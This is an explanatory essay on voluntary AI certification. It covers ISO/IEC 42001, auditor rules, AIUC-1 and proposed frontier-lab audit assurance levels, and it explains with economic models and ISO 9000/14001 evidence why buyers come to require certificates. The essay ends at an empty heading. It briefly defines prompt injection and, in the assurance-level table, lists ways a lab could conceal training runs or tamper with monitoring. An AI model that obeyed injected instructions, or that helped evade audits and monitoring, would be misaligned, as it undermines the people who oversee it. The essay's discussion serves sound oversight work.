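# Voluntary AI certification: how it can bind AI companies without a legal mandate, and how much participation it needs

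## What is a voluntary AI certificate, and who asks for one?

A voluntary AI certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that an AI company, or one of its products, meets written requirements that the law does not impose. These certificates have become more common while legislation has moved slowly. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that the European Union has postponed some of its most demanding AI rules to 2027 and 2028, and that the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Meanwhile, companies that buy AI still have to decide which suppliers to trust.

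Suppose a bank wants software to answer customers' questions about their loans, and it can lawfully buy from either of two suppliers with similar products and prices. One holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The other has no certificate but has published a set of AI principles and offers to answer any questions from the bank's risk department.

If the bank prefers the uncertified supplier, it has to find out for itself how that company builds, tests and corrects its system, which banks find hard. IANS's *How Banking CISOs are Getting Ahead of Third-Party Risk in 2026* (2026) reviews nearly 290 conversations with security leaders at banks. Supplier risk was among the top three topics, partly because AI suppliers bring in dependencies that older assessments were not designed to catch. A certificate can spare the bank some of that work, and PYMNTS's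 *ISO 42001 May Become a Payments AI Governance Benchmark* (2026) describes ISO 42001 moving into payments and banking. How much the bank learns from the certificate depends on who issued it and what it covers.

### From standard to certificate

A standard is a written set of requirements that a product, system or organisation can be checked against. An audit is an outside party's examination of whether claims are true or requirements are met. Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a standard has been met. Accreditation is a higher authority's approval of the certifying body.

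ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) sorts checks by who carries them out. A company that vouches for itself makes a "declaration", and a buyer that inspects a supplier carries out a second-party check. Certification has to come from somebody who is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. The uncertified supplier's principles are a declaration, and the bank's questionnaire is a second-party check. Even a certificate carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, so a bank that wants a guarantee has to write it into the contract.

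Company pledges count as declarations rather than certificates. A pledge can be more ambitious than any standard, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that the company keeps it, and the company can rewrite it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), who argue for certification in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, observe that unverified disclosures earn only limited trust, and that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft its Ethics & Society division. A certifier, by contrast, repeats its checks and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the requirements.

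The certificate that the AI developer Anthropic announced in January 2025 shows what each party does. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard, but ISO does not issue certificates. Anthropic (2025) reported that the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited a firm called Schellman, which certified Anthropic. A potential customer, such as a bank considering Anthropic's model Claude, can look up the certificate on Anthropic's website. The announcement rightly lists Anthropic's own voluntary commitments separately.

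In Britain the accreditor is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). It gave its first accreditation for this standard to the British Standards Institution (BSI), which announced it in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). According to UKAS, accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. UKAS does not recheck each company the certifier has certified.

ISO recommends that certifiers follow its general rules for certification, but lets each certifier decide whether to seek accreditation. A supplier can therefore hold a certificate from a body that no authority has examined, so a careful bank checks who accredited the certifier as well as who issued the certificate.

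### What a certificate can cover

Certificates with similar names can cover different things: how an organisation manages its AI, how one product behaves, or how safe and secure a whole AI laboratory is.

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is a management standard for any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. The organisation first decides which of its activities its management system will cover. Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, estimates the likelihood of each risk and its consequences for people and society, and compares the results with those criteria.

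Next, the company chooses its controls, the measures that limit risks, and compares them with a reference list in the standard's annex. It may leave out listed controls, but it has to justify each choice in a document called the statement of applicability. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The company then carries out monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrections.

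For the bank's certified supplier, this might mean identifying the risk that the software misstates a repayment date, deciding how often that may happen, adding a human check for certain questions, and recording the reasons. The auditor checks whether the supplier has done all this properly, but the supplier itself decides what error rate is acceptable. Two companies that accept very different levels of risk can therefore both conform, and the bank cannot tell from the certificate which is which. Bologa likewise points out that certifying the large developers does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

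A certificate's scope can also be narrow. The security company Suprema's certificate covered AI in two named series of devices and one software platform, according to *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026). A buyer of the company's other products would learn little from it.

A second standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers. A certifier may not sell its certification clients advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, under any name, or outsource the certification work. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and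 at least 24 hours of relevant training.

These rules are sensible for auditing a management system. One year of AI-related work is little preparation for judging the inner workings of an advanced model, though the certifier must also put together a team whose combined skills cover the client's technology.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the client to report, before the audit, any records, source code or raw data that it will not show. If the certifier concludes that it cannot carry out the audit without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access. The certificate must state that it does not authorise product labelling, and must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. Our bank should ask for that statement, since it lists the controls that the supplier decided to leave out. The standard appeared in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced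 its certificate.

AIUC-1 certifies a single product, an AI agent, which is software that can take actions as well as produce answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. It involves an annual audit and quarterly technical retests, and addresses dangers such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message hijack the agent. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that the vendor chooses which agent to certify, and advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

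AIUC-1 also involves fewer separate organizations. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the accompanying insurance. ISO's vocabulary allows an accreditor to get its authority from a scheme's owner, but a buyer then has no separate authority to turn to. Zeltser recommends asking for both certificates, because AIUC-1 covers the AI agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the company manages its AI.

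An outsider could not learn from either scheme whether a frontier lab, a company developing AI at or near the most capable level, is safe as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking one product is not enough. A lab runs many models at once, and some are used only internally, with wider permissions than the public version. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and miss a more dangerous system at the same lab. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could also run it without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

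Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels. They have a stake in the field, because Brundage works at the audit institute AVERI, which AIUC and the nonprofit Fathom fund, and the co-authors include people from AIUC and Fathom.

The levels measure how far an outsider can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whether it is favorable or not. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are very poor.

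| Level | Time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly testing from outside, plus some internal information | Standard tests of one system turned up no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
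| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, internal records, staff interviews | The lab followed its stated practices in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | The lab is very probably not hiding a major training run or a serious safety gap | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
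| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks built into hardware, surprise inspections | The claims hold even if the lab is actively trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The largest step is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a clean result is much stronger evidence against carelessness than against fraud. At level 1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit. They still recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They connect level 4 with arms control, where rivals such as the United States and China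 would need proof that did not depend on goodwill.

These are proposed levels of auditing. To turn them into a certificate, someone would still have to write the standard a lab must meet and decide who may confirm that the lab meets it. Fathom has developed one option, in which governments license private verifiers.

### Who can refuse, and when a certificate becomes unavoidable

A gatekeeper is a customer, insurer or public purchaser that can refuse to do business with an uncertified firm. If one bank refuses to buy from a supplier, the supplier loses one contract, so customers matter mainly when many of them ask for the same certificate.

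Insurers can refuse cover to an AI developer or to the businesses that build on its models, and those businesses may then look for a different supplier. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI because they know too little about the risks to price them. Audits could supply some of the missing information.

Public purchasers can refuse to buy AI systems that have not been audited. Unlike a law, this condition binds only companies that want government contracts. Brundage and colleagues would like to see such conditions in public procurement, with the strictest reserved for high-stakes fields such as health and defence.

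When enough gatekeepers refuse to deal with uncertified firms, a certificate can become de facto mandatory, meaning that no law requires it but most firms in the market can't afford to go without it. To test for this, one can measure the share of spending closed to uncertified firms. Suppose a country's banks spend $1 billion a year on AI software, and banks responsible for $600 million of that buy only from certified suppliers. The closed share is then 60%. Half the market would be a reasonable threshold, although a smaller loss could ruin a supplier with thin margins. Whoever runs the test should set the threshold before looking at the figures.

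A buyer counts towards the closed share only if it refuses to buy from uncertified suppliers. A bank that gives certified suppliers a few extra points but still buys from others doesn't count, and neither does a buyer that accepts a substitute for the certificate. Today's General Counsel's *How AI Vendors Are Reshaping Third-Party Risk Management* describes suppliers demonstrating alignment with ISO/IEC 42001 either through certification or by mapping their own practices to its requirements, so a supplier can do without the certificate as long as buyers accept the mapping.

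The number of certificates is a poor measure of participation, because companies may get certified for marketing even when no customer requires it. Indirect refusals to buy from uncertified companies do count as participation. For example, if a bank buys only from insured suppliers, and insurers cover only certified ones, an uncertified company can't sell to the bank even though the bank never asks for a certificate.

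The answer also depends on which market is being measured. A developer without a certificate might be shut out of most bank spending and still sell millions of subscriptions to people who have never heard of ISO/IEC 42001.

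## Why can lacking a certificate cost a company sales when no law requires it?

A buyer needs a reason to turn away uncertified suppliers, because it may miss a better or cheaper product. The best-known economic explanation starts from the fact that sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do.

### Buyers who can't see quality

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains the problem using second-hand cars. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so both sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average gets worse, so buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

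In Akerlof's numerical example, this goes on until nobody trades. To put it in dollars, suppose cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. At $750, the average car on offer is worth only about $560 to a buyer, and every lower price fails in the same way.

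Something similar could happen to the bank that wants software to answer questions about loans. Suppose half the suppliers test their software carefully. Their product is worth $100,000 a year to the bank and costs them $80,000 to provide. The other half skip most of the testing, and their product is worth $40,000 and costs $20,000. A bank that can't tell them apart will pay up to $70,000, so the careful suppliers lose at least $10,000 on each sale and eventually leave the market. The bank would have paid $90,000 for carefully tested software, but no supplier could prove that its software had been carefully tested.

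Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's argument to AI. They argue that a company that pays for safety teams and staged attacks on its own systems can't charge extra for them, because careless rivals use the same marketing language. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to be more financially successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and covers investors, not customers. Still, if professional investors struggle to judge AI companies, most purchasing departments probably do too.

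Uncertainty can also put off a buyer that expects two products to be equally good on average. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely the results could vary), and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose a bank expects a return of $500,000 from either of two suppliers, with a standard deviation of $300,000 for the uncertified one and $100,000 for the certified one. If λ is 0.5, the uncertified supplier is worth $350,000 to the bank and the certified one $450,000. The certificate is therefore worth $100,000 to this bank, provided that it narrows the range of likely results.

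However, companies can also reassure buyers without a certificate. Akerlof lists guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have kept up sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' losses. An unknown startup can't offer much of either, whereas Google has a famous name and enough money to honour its guarantees. A missing certificate should therefore hurt small AI suppliers sooner than frontier labs. But a good name is still poor evidence about rare and severe failures, because customers can't punish a company for an accident that hasn't happened yet.

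### When a certificate separates good suppliers from bad

A certificate solves the bank's problem only if careless suppliers don't find it worth getting. Spence (1973) worked out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* for job applicants who use education to show employers that they are able. In his example, education doesn't make anyone more productive, but employers can still learn from it because getting it takes less money and effort overall for able applicants.

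For AI suppliers, let B be the extra profit that a certificate brings through additional sales. The certificate separates the two kinds of supplier if both of these hold:

- cost to a careful supplier < B
- cost to a careless supplier > B

Suppose B, the supplier's gain from being certified before subtracting the cost, is $500,000. A careful supplier already runs tests and keeps records, so certification costs it only $200,000 and leaves it $300,000 better off. A careless supplier would have to start from scratch, which would cost $700,000 and leave it $200,000 worse off, so it doesn't apply. The bank can therefore treat the certificate as a sign of care.

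If the certifier accepts well-written documents only, the careless supplier's cost might fall to $250,000. Both suppliers would then get certified, and the bank would learn nothing from the certificate. The same thing can happen if many more customers demand the certificate and B rises to $800,000, though a careless supplier that does the required work will have improved.

ISO/IEC 42001 probably meets Spence's condition only in part. A disorganised company will find a management system expensive to set up. But each company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, so a well-organised one that tolerates frequent errors may pay no more than a cautious one. Akerlof adds that the certifier must be credible too. He notes that pupils of unreliable schools have worse economic prospects because employers can't trust the schools' judgement.

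In Spence's example, a requirement separates able applicants from less able ones only if it is neither too easy nor too strict. Employers pay 2 to applicants with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs less able applicants 1 and able ones 0.5. If employers require 1.5 units, a less able applicant who enrolled would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without education. An able applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and enrols. If employers require only 0.8 units, everyone enrols, and if they require 2.5, nobody does. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, and a stricter one within that range costs able applicants more without giving employers more information.

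The example also shows how applicants can lose income even though their ability hasn't changed. If the two groups are equally large and nobody uses education as a signal, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. Once employers ask for 1.5 units of education, the less able get 1. The able get 1.25 after paying for their education, so they are worse off too. Yet none of them can gain by skipping it, because employers would then assume they were less able and pay them 1. Similarly, AI companies could all be paying for a certificate that most of them would prefer didn't exist.

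### How silence becomes suspicious

Buyers may also rate an uncertified supplier lower because they wonder why it has offered no proof. Economists call the resulting process unravelling. Grossman set out the argument in 1981 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom published a version the same year.

Suppose four suppliers sell software worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000 and $40,000 to a bank. Each knows the quality of its own product and can prove it at almost no cost. If all four stay silent, the bank pays each the average, $70,000. The best supplier can earn $30,000 more by proving its quality, so it does. The bank now knows that the best supplier isn't among the silent ones and lowers its offer to them, which gives the next supplier a reason to do the same.

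| Value of the products whose makers are still silent | What the bank pays a silent supplier | What the best silent supplier gains from proof |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| $60,000, $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | nothing |

At the end, only the worst supplier is silent, and its silence gives it away. No law has required anyone to disclose anything.

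A buyer can apply the same reasoning to partial disclosures. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has lower lifetime costs. A wary customer would ask which comparisons he left out. If an AI supplier publishes its results on three safety tests, a buyer can likewise ask about the other tests it could have run.

### Why companies can often stay silent

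In practice many sellers disclose nothing. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review by Dranove and Jin (2010), treats the reasons for this as one of three main theoretical issues. The simplest reason is cost. If a certificate costs $15,000 in the example above, the two best suppliers still gain from getting one. The third would gain only $10,000, so it doesn't get one and the process stops. The bank then pays $50,000 for an uncertified product without knowing whether it is worth $60,000 or $40,000. If a certificate costs $35,000, even the best supplier has no reason to get one.

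Whether a certificate is worth buying can also depend on how many other suppliers have one. If the third supplier already had a $15,000 certificate, the bank would pay silent suppliers only $40,000. The third supplier would keep its certificate because it earns $45,000 after paying for it, even though it would not have bought one if it had started without it.

Unravelling also depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for a closer guess, and senders earned more for a higher guess. In theory, every sender with a number from 2 to 5 should disclose it, and a receiver who is shown nothing should guess 1.

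Senders disclosed high numbers but withheld low ones. Their beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence when they didn't get repeated feedback, so senders with low numbers were right to expect that they could get away with withholding them.

AI buyers rarely get quick or regular feedback. A bank might choose a supplier every few years, and it could take months to discover that the software has been misstating repayment dates. Individual chatbot subscribers may never find out that anything was wrong. But a purchasing department can ask about certification on its standard form, so uncertified suppliers have to disclose that they aren't certified, even if the staff wouldn't have been suspicious of their silence.

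Even a suspicious buyer can have trouble interpreting a missing certificate. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers don't know their own quality, bad sellers can stay silent and be mistaken for them. This applies to AI, where developers often don't know how a model will behave in unusual conditions.

Certifiers can make a missing certificate harder to interpret by keeping failed applications secret. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, give several reasons they might do this, including applicants' desire to avoid the stigma of rejection. Buyers then can't tell whether an AI company without a certificate failed the audit, is waiting for the result, or never applied. If certifiers published their rejections, buyers could at least identify the companies that failed, but companies would have more reason not to apply.

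Companies with good products sometimes choose not to disclose their quality, even when disclosure is free. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that this can happen when products differ in several ways and customers want different things. Better-informed customers may become more sensitive to price, and the resulting competition can cost a company more than it gains from revealing its quality. For example, if one AI supplier is better at privacy and another at accuracy, both could earn more while customers are unsure of the difference.

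A more serious objection for AI companies is that disclosure can be used against them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak. A risk that the company recorded and didn't fix can do it more damage than one it never acknowledged, and a rival that says little avoids the problem. In the four-supplier example, suppose a certificate costs $15,000 and the records behind it add $20,000 a year in expected legal costs. No supplier applies when the total is $35,000.

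Certification avoids part of the risk of disclosure, because the public sees the auditor's conclusion but not the evidence. Tomei and colleagues describe audits as a possible middle way between keeping a company's technology secret and disclosing it fully. An auditor can learn about a weakness in a model's safeguards without telling the company's rivals how to exploit it.

The legal danger is harder to remove. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has a record of the risks its managers accepted. If one of those risks later leads to an injury, the victim's lawyers may be able to obtain that record in court. It could help the company by showing that managers took the risk seriously, or hurt it by showing that they knew about the risk. Companies that expect to be sued, as frontier labs do, have good reason to worry about this, so a certificate has to bring them enough extra business to justify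 the legal risk.

### Saving work and avoiding blame

A buyer may insist on a certificate even if it learns nothing about a supplier's quality from the lack of one. One reason is that a single audit can replace many questionnaires. Suppose 200 banks each send a questionnaire to the same five AI suppliers, and each questionnaire takes $2,000 of staff time, counting both sides. The 1,000 questionnaires would cost $2 million. Five audits at $100,000 each would cost $500,000, and if each bank spent $200 checking each certificate, that would add $200,000. The total would be $700,000, a saving of $1.3 million.

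A certificate saves a supplier money only if it has enough customers. Replacing a questionnaire with a certificate saves $1,800 per customer, so a supplier needs 56 customers to recover the cost of a $100,000 audit. The cheapest frontier lab audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost at least $300,000, which would require at least 167 customers. A large lab has far more business customers than that, but a startup with ten clients would spend less by filling in the questionnaires.

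Once most suppliers have certificates, buying from one without a certificate means extra work for the customer. A bank might not bother with a separate assessment of that supplier for a $20,000 contract, but it would for a $5 million one. A certificate also saves less work if banks keep sending their own questions, and they have reason to, since it may not cover the product they want to buy. With AI, they would also want to know whether the supplier has changed the model since the audit.

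Purchasing officers also have a reason to prefer certified suppliers because a certificate makes them less likely to be blamed for a failure. Suppose the bank's two possible suppliers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious failure. If the certified supplier fails, the officer can show that she followed accepted practice, and her superiors blame her one time in ten. If the uncertified supplier fails, they ask why she chose it and blame her half the time. Her risk of being blamed is therefore 0.2% with the certified supplier and 1% with the uncertified one. The bank faces the same risk of failure either way, and it pays any extra cost of the certified product.

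This is an argument from incentives, and the percentages are only illustrative. But it fits the old saying in corporate computing that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. A famous name can protect a purchasing officer too, so she may feel safe choosing a well-known frontier lab that has no certificate. That would change if other banks began to require certificates, because she would then have to explain why she had ignored a precaution they were taking.

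### Did ISO 9000 certificates bring in business?

The closest test of these ideas comes from manufacturing. ISO 9000 is a family of quality-management standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company is run rather than how good each product is. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King (2006) followed American manufacturing facilities over 11 years. They found that facilities grew faster after certification and that operational improvements didn't explain the growth. The effect was greater where buyers found it harder to get information about suppliers.

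These results suggest that customers were responding to the certificate itself, as the signalling argument predicts. They fit the questionnaire argument equally well, since a shared audit saves the most work when a supplier is hard to investigate. However, manufacturers choose when to get certified, and some may do so because they are about to win a large customer that asks for a certificate. Part of the growth might have come with that customer anyway.

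If AI buyers behave like those manufacturers' customers, certificates should bring the most new business to obscure suppliers. Frontier labs should gain less, because they are watched so closely that their customers can already read about them every day. Terlaak and King measured how much certified facilities grew, which is weaker evidence of pressure than customers refusing to buy from uncertified ones.

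## When do business customers refuse suppliers without a certificate?

In a 1991 survey of large firms in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Spain and Switzerland, more than half required their suppliers to hold an ISO 9000 certificate (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson 2002, *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*). Other customers have asked for certificates without making clear what suppliers would lose by not getting one, and many suppliers ignored these requests.

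### How ISO 9000 spread through supply chains

The first ISO 9000 certificates date from 1987. Most of the early ones went to British organisations, because ISO had based the standard on a British one that companies there already used. In September 1993, Britain had 28,096 of the world's 46,571 certificates, or 60%. By December 1998, the world total had reached 271,847 and Britain's share had fallen to 22%. Over the same period, the number in the United States rose from 2,059 to 24,987, and the number in China rose from 35 to 8,245. Certification cost the average firm about $187,000 in 1996.

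Guler and colleagues looked for the pressures behind this growth in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They used government spending as a share of the economy to represent the state's power as a customer, and the stock of foreign investment to represent the presence of multinational companies. They measured each country's exposure to certificates through trade by multiplying each trading partner's number of certificates by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade. A partner with 10,000 certificates would add 2,500 to the measure if it accounted for half of the country's trade, but only 100 if it accounted for a tenth.

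The study compared each country with itself over time, so lasting national differences can't explain the results. A 10% rise in foreign investment relative to the economy was associated with roughly 4% more certificates, and a 10% rise in exposure through trade with roughly 7% more. Certificates also became more common in a country when they spread in other countries that traded the same kinds of products, which suggests that some companies were keeping up with foreign competitors.

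The evidence about governments is weaker. Government spending had a significant effect in the main analysis but not in a check using a simpler statistical method, which Guler and colleagues consider unsuitable for their data. The measure also includes spending on schools and hospitals, much of which has little to do with buying from certified suppliers. And we can't tell from national totals whether any particular company got certified because a customer threatened to leave.

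Charles Corbett's *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006) uses a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a common account of how the standard spread. In that account, European firms certified first and then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. Other firms in the suppliers' countries then adopted the standard too, even if they didn't export to Europe. The survey results were consistent with part of the worldwide spread having happened this way.

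If AI certificates spread in the same way, European banks could influence AI developers in countries whose governments have no interest in the subject. A developer in Seoul might get certified to keep a customer in Frankfurt. Its local rivals might then get certified to avoid looking worse, even though none of their own customers had asked for a certificate.

### Ford and General Motors ask for ISO 14001

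ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9000, covers how a company manages its effects on the environment. It sets no limits on pollution beyond a commitment to obey the law. On 21 September 1999, Ford told its suppliers to get at least one manufacturing site certified to ISO 14001 by the end of 2001, and every site that shipped products to Ford by 1 July 2003, according to a press release carried by The Auto Channel (1999). General Motors announced a similar requirement within hours, with a deadline of the end of 2002. Quality Digest reported that each company expected its requirement to affect about 5,000 suppliers.

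Ford would accept only accredited certification. General Motors "strongly preferred" confirmation by an outside body, but a supplier could meet its requirement without a certificate if a responsible executive declared in writing that the site conformed.

Delmas and Montiel (2007), in *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain*, examined what 3,152 supplier plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico did next. All of the plants sold directly to carmakers. The share of American plants with a certificate rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 8.5% in 2001, 20.5% in 2002 and 27.4% in June 2003. By then DaimlerChrysler had made the same demand, so the country's three biggest carmakers had all asked for certificates, but nearly three-quarters of the American plants still didn't have one.

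More surprisingly, selling to one of those three companies made no statistically significant difference to whether a plant got certified. This isn't strong evidence that big customers can't impose a certificate, because the comparison isn't clean. Plants that didn't sell to the three American companies often sold to Toyota, which gave preference to certified suppliers, or to Nissan, which was also asking for environmental management systems. A General Motors supplier that submitted a declaration would have counted as uncertified. The data also end in June 2003, just before Ford's final deadline, so they don't cover what happened to suppliers that missed it.

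Delmas and Montiel suggest that the penalties may not have been credible enough. A Ford supplier that missed the deadline could lose its preferred ("Q1") status. It could still supply Ford, but it would find it harder to win new contracts or keep existing ones. Certification alone cost from under $50,000 for a small firm to over $200,000 for a larger one, before any changes to the factory, so a supplier that doubted Ford would act on its threat had good reason to wait.

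The same plants had been more willing to adopt QS 9000, the three carmakers' own version of the ISO 9000 quality standard, and about 62% of them held it. The carmakers had already punished suppliers for failing to meet their ISO 9000 requirements, so the threat was easier to believe. The higher uptake may also be because QS 9000 had been around since 1994, and because a carmaker has a more direct interest in whether its brakes work than in how a supplier handles its waste.

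Ford eventually enforced its rule. Ford's *Environmental Performance*, a page from a later company report, states that all of its preferred production suppliers had certificates by 2006. That count excluded any supplier that missed the deadline, because it lost its preferred status. But Ford had also made preferred status a condition of being considered for future business, so by then an uncertified supplier could lose sales.

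The American carmakers could have caused only a small part of the worldwide growth in ISO 14001. The number of certificates rose from 7,887 at the end of 1998 to 22,897 at the end of 2000, but North America accounted for only 7% of the later total, according to ISHN's *U.S. Interest Lags in ISO Standards*. The carmakers may have had more influence within the United States, where the 672 certified plants in Delmas and Montiel's sample were equivalent to almost a fifth of all ISO 14001 certificates at the end of 2003.

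Some suppliers were much more likely to comply than others. Delmas and Montiel estimated that in 2002 a plant owned by a company no more than six years old had a 44% chance of being certified, compared with 25% for older ones. This fits the signalling argument, because new companies had no reputation to rely on. Makers of specialised parts, such as seat assemblies, had a 30% chance, compared with 23% for makers of basic products such as paint. A factory set up to make seats for particular car models can't easily find another buyer. Plants with a larger share of customers outside the car industry were less likely to get certified, probably because they depended less on carmakers.

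### Which AI purchasing rules can cost a supplier the sale?

These cases show why it matters whether a customer requires certification or only asks about it. A customer that asks about certification on a purchasing form may still give the contract to an uncertified supplier.

| What the customer does | What an uncertified supplier can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about certificates | Answer "no" and explain what it does instead | A bank's supplier questionnaire |
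| Prefers certified suppliers | Win with a better product or price | Toyota and ISO 14001 |
| Requires a certificate or a substitute | Provide the substitute | General Motors and ISO 14001 |
| Requires the certificate | Get certified or lose future business | Ford's rule for preferred suppliers |

Microsoft's rules for its suppliers are an example from AI that comes close to the last row. Its Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme covers suppliers that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data, or that use AI systems in their work. These suppliers must show every year that they comply with Microsoft's data protection requirements, and Microsoft doesn't let new suppliers start work until they have done this.

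The tenth version of those requirements added a section on AI. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR*, Microsoft said it would issue no new purchase orders to suppliers using AI until they met the new section and, where applicable, completed an independent assessment. A supplier could submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of being assessed against the AI requirements. The article comes from Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic. Schellman sells this kind of certification, so it benefits if suppliers choose it.

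A supplier can therefore lose the purchase order, but the certificate is only one way to get it. Drata's *Microsoft Supplier Security Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program v11 Overview*, a guide from a company that sells compliance software, likewise lists ISO/IEC 42001 as an accepted alternative for "sensitive use" of AI. Schellman's article calls the certificate both a "carve-out" and a "requirement", so it may be mandatory for some suppliers. Microsoft's *FY26 SSPA Program Guide v12* also has a separate section for supplier profiles that need additional independent assurance. For suppliers that can choose, Microsoft's rule requires an outside check but not this particular certificate.

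Suppliers may get a certificate even when every customer accepts an alternative, because one certificate can replace several assessments. Suppose an assessment for Microsoft costs a supplier $40,000 a year and no other customer will accept it. Two other customers each require their own assessment, at $20,000 a year, but would accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The three assessments cost $80,000 a year and the certificate costs $70,000, so the supplier saves $10,000 a year by getting the certificate. If enough suppliers did this, Microsoft could later stop accepting the assessment without losing many of them.

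Customers already use SOC 2 reports in a similar way. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant describes how a service company, such as a software supplier, protects its customers' data. A "Type 2" report also covers whether those safeguards worked over a period, usually several months. The supplier can give the same report to every customer that asks. Drata lists both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 among the documents that Microsoft accepts in place of its own assessments.

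In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion and lists any exceptions but doesn't certify that the company has met a standard, so the report isn't a certificate. A supplier with a long list of failures can still hand over a report, so a customer that makes one a condition of the sale but doesn't read it won't learn whether its data is safe.

Microsoft keeps changing its requirements. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) describes a version due to take effect on 30 March 2026 with 63 requirements, down from 67, mainly because Microsoft consolidated or refined those on AI. Unlike a law, a purchasing rule can change within months, which is useful when the technology is moving fast. But Microsoft can loosen its rules just as quickly if they get in the way of buying something it wants.

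Rules like Microsoft's mostly affect companies that use AI to provide a service, such as a marketing agency that writes advertisements with a chatbot. The agency might pass some of Microsoft's questions on to the model's developer. But as a small customer of a large lab, the agency can't make the lab answer.

### Why it is harder to refuse a frontier lab

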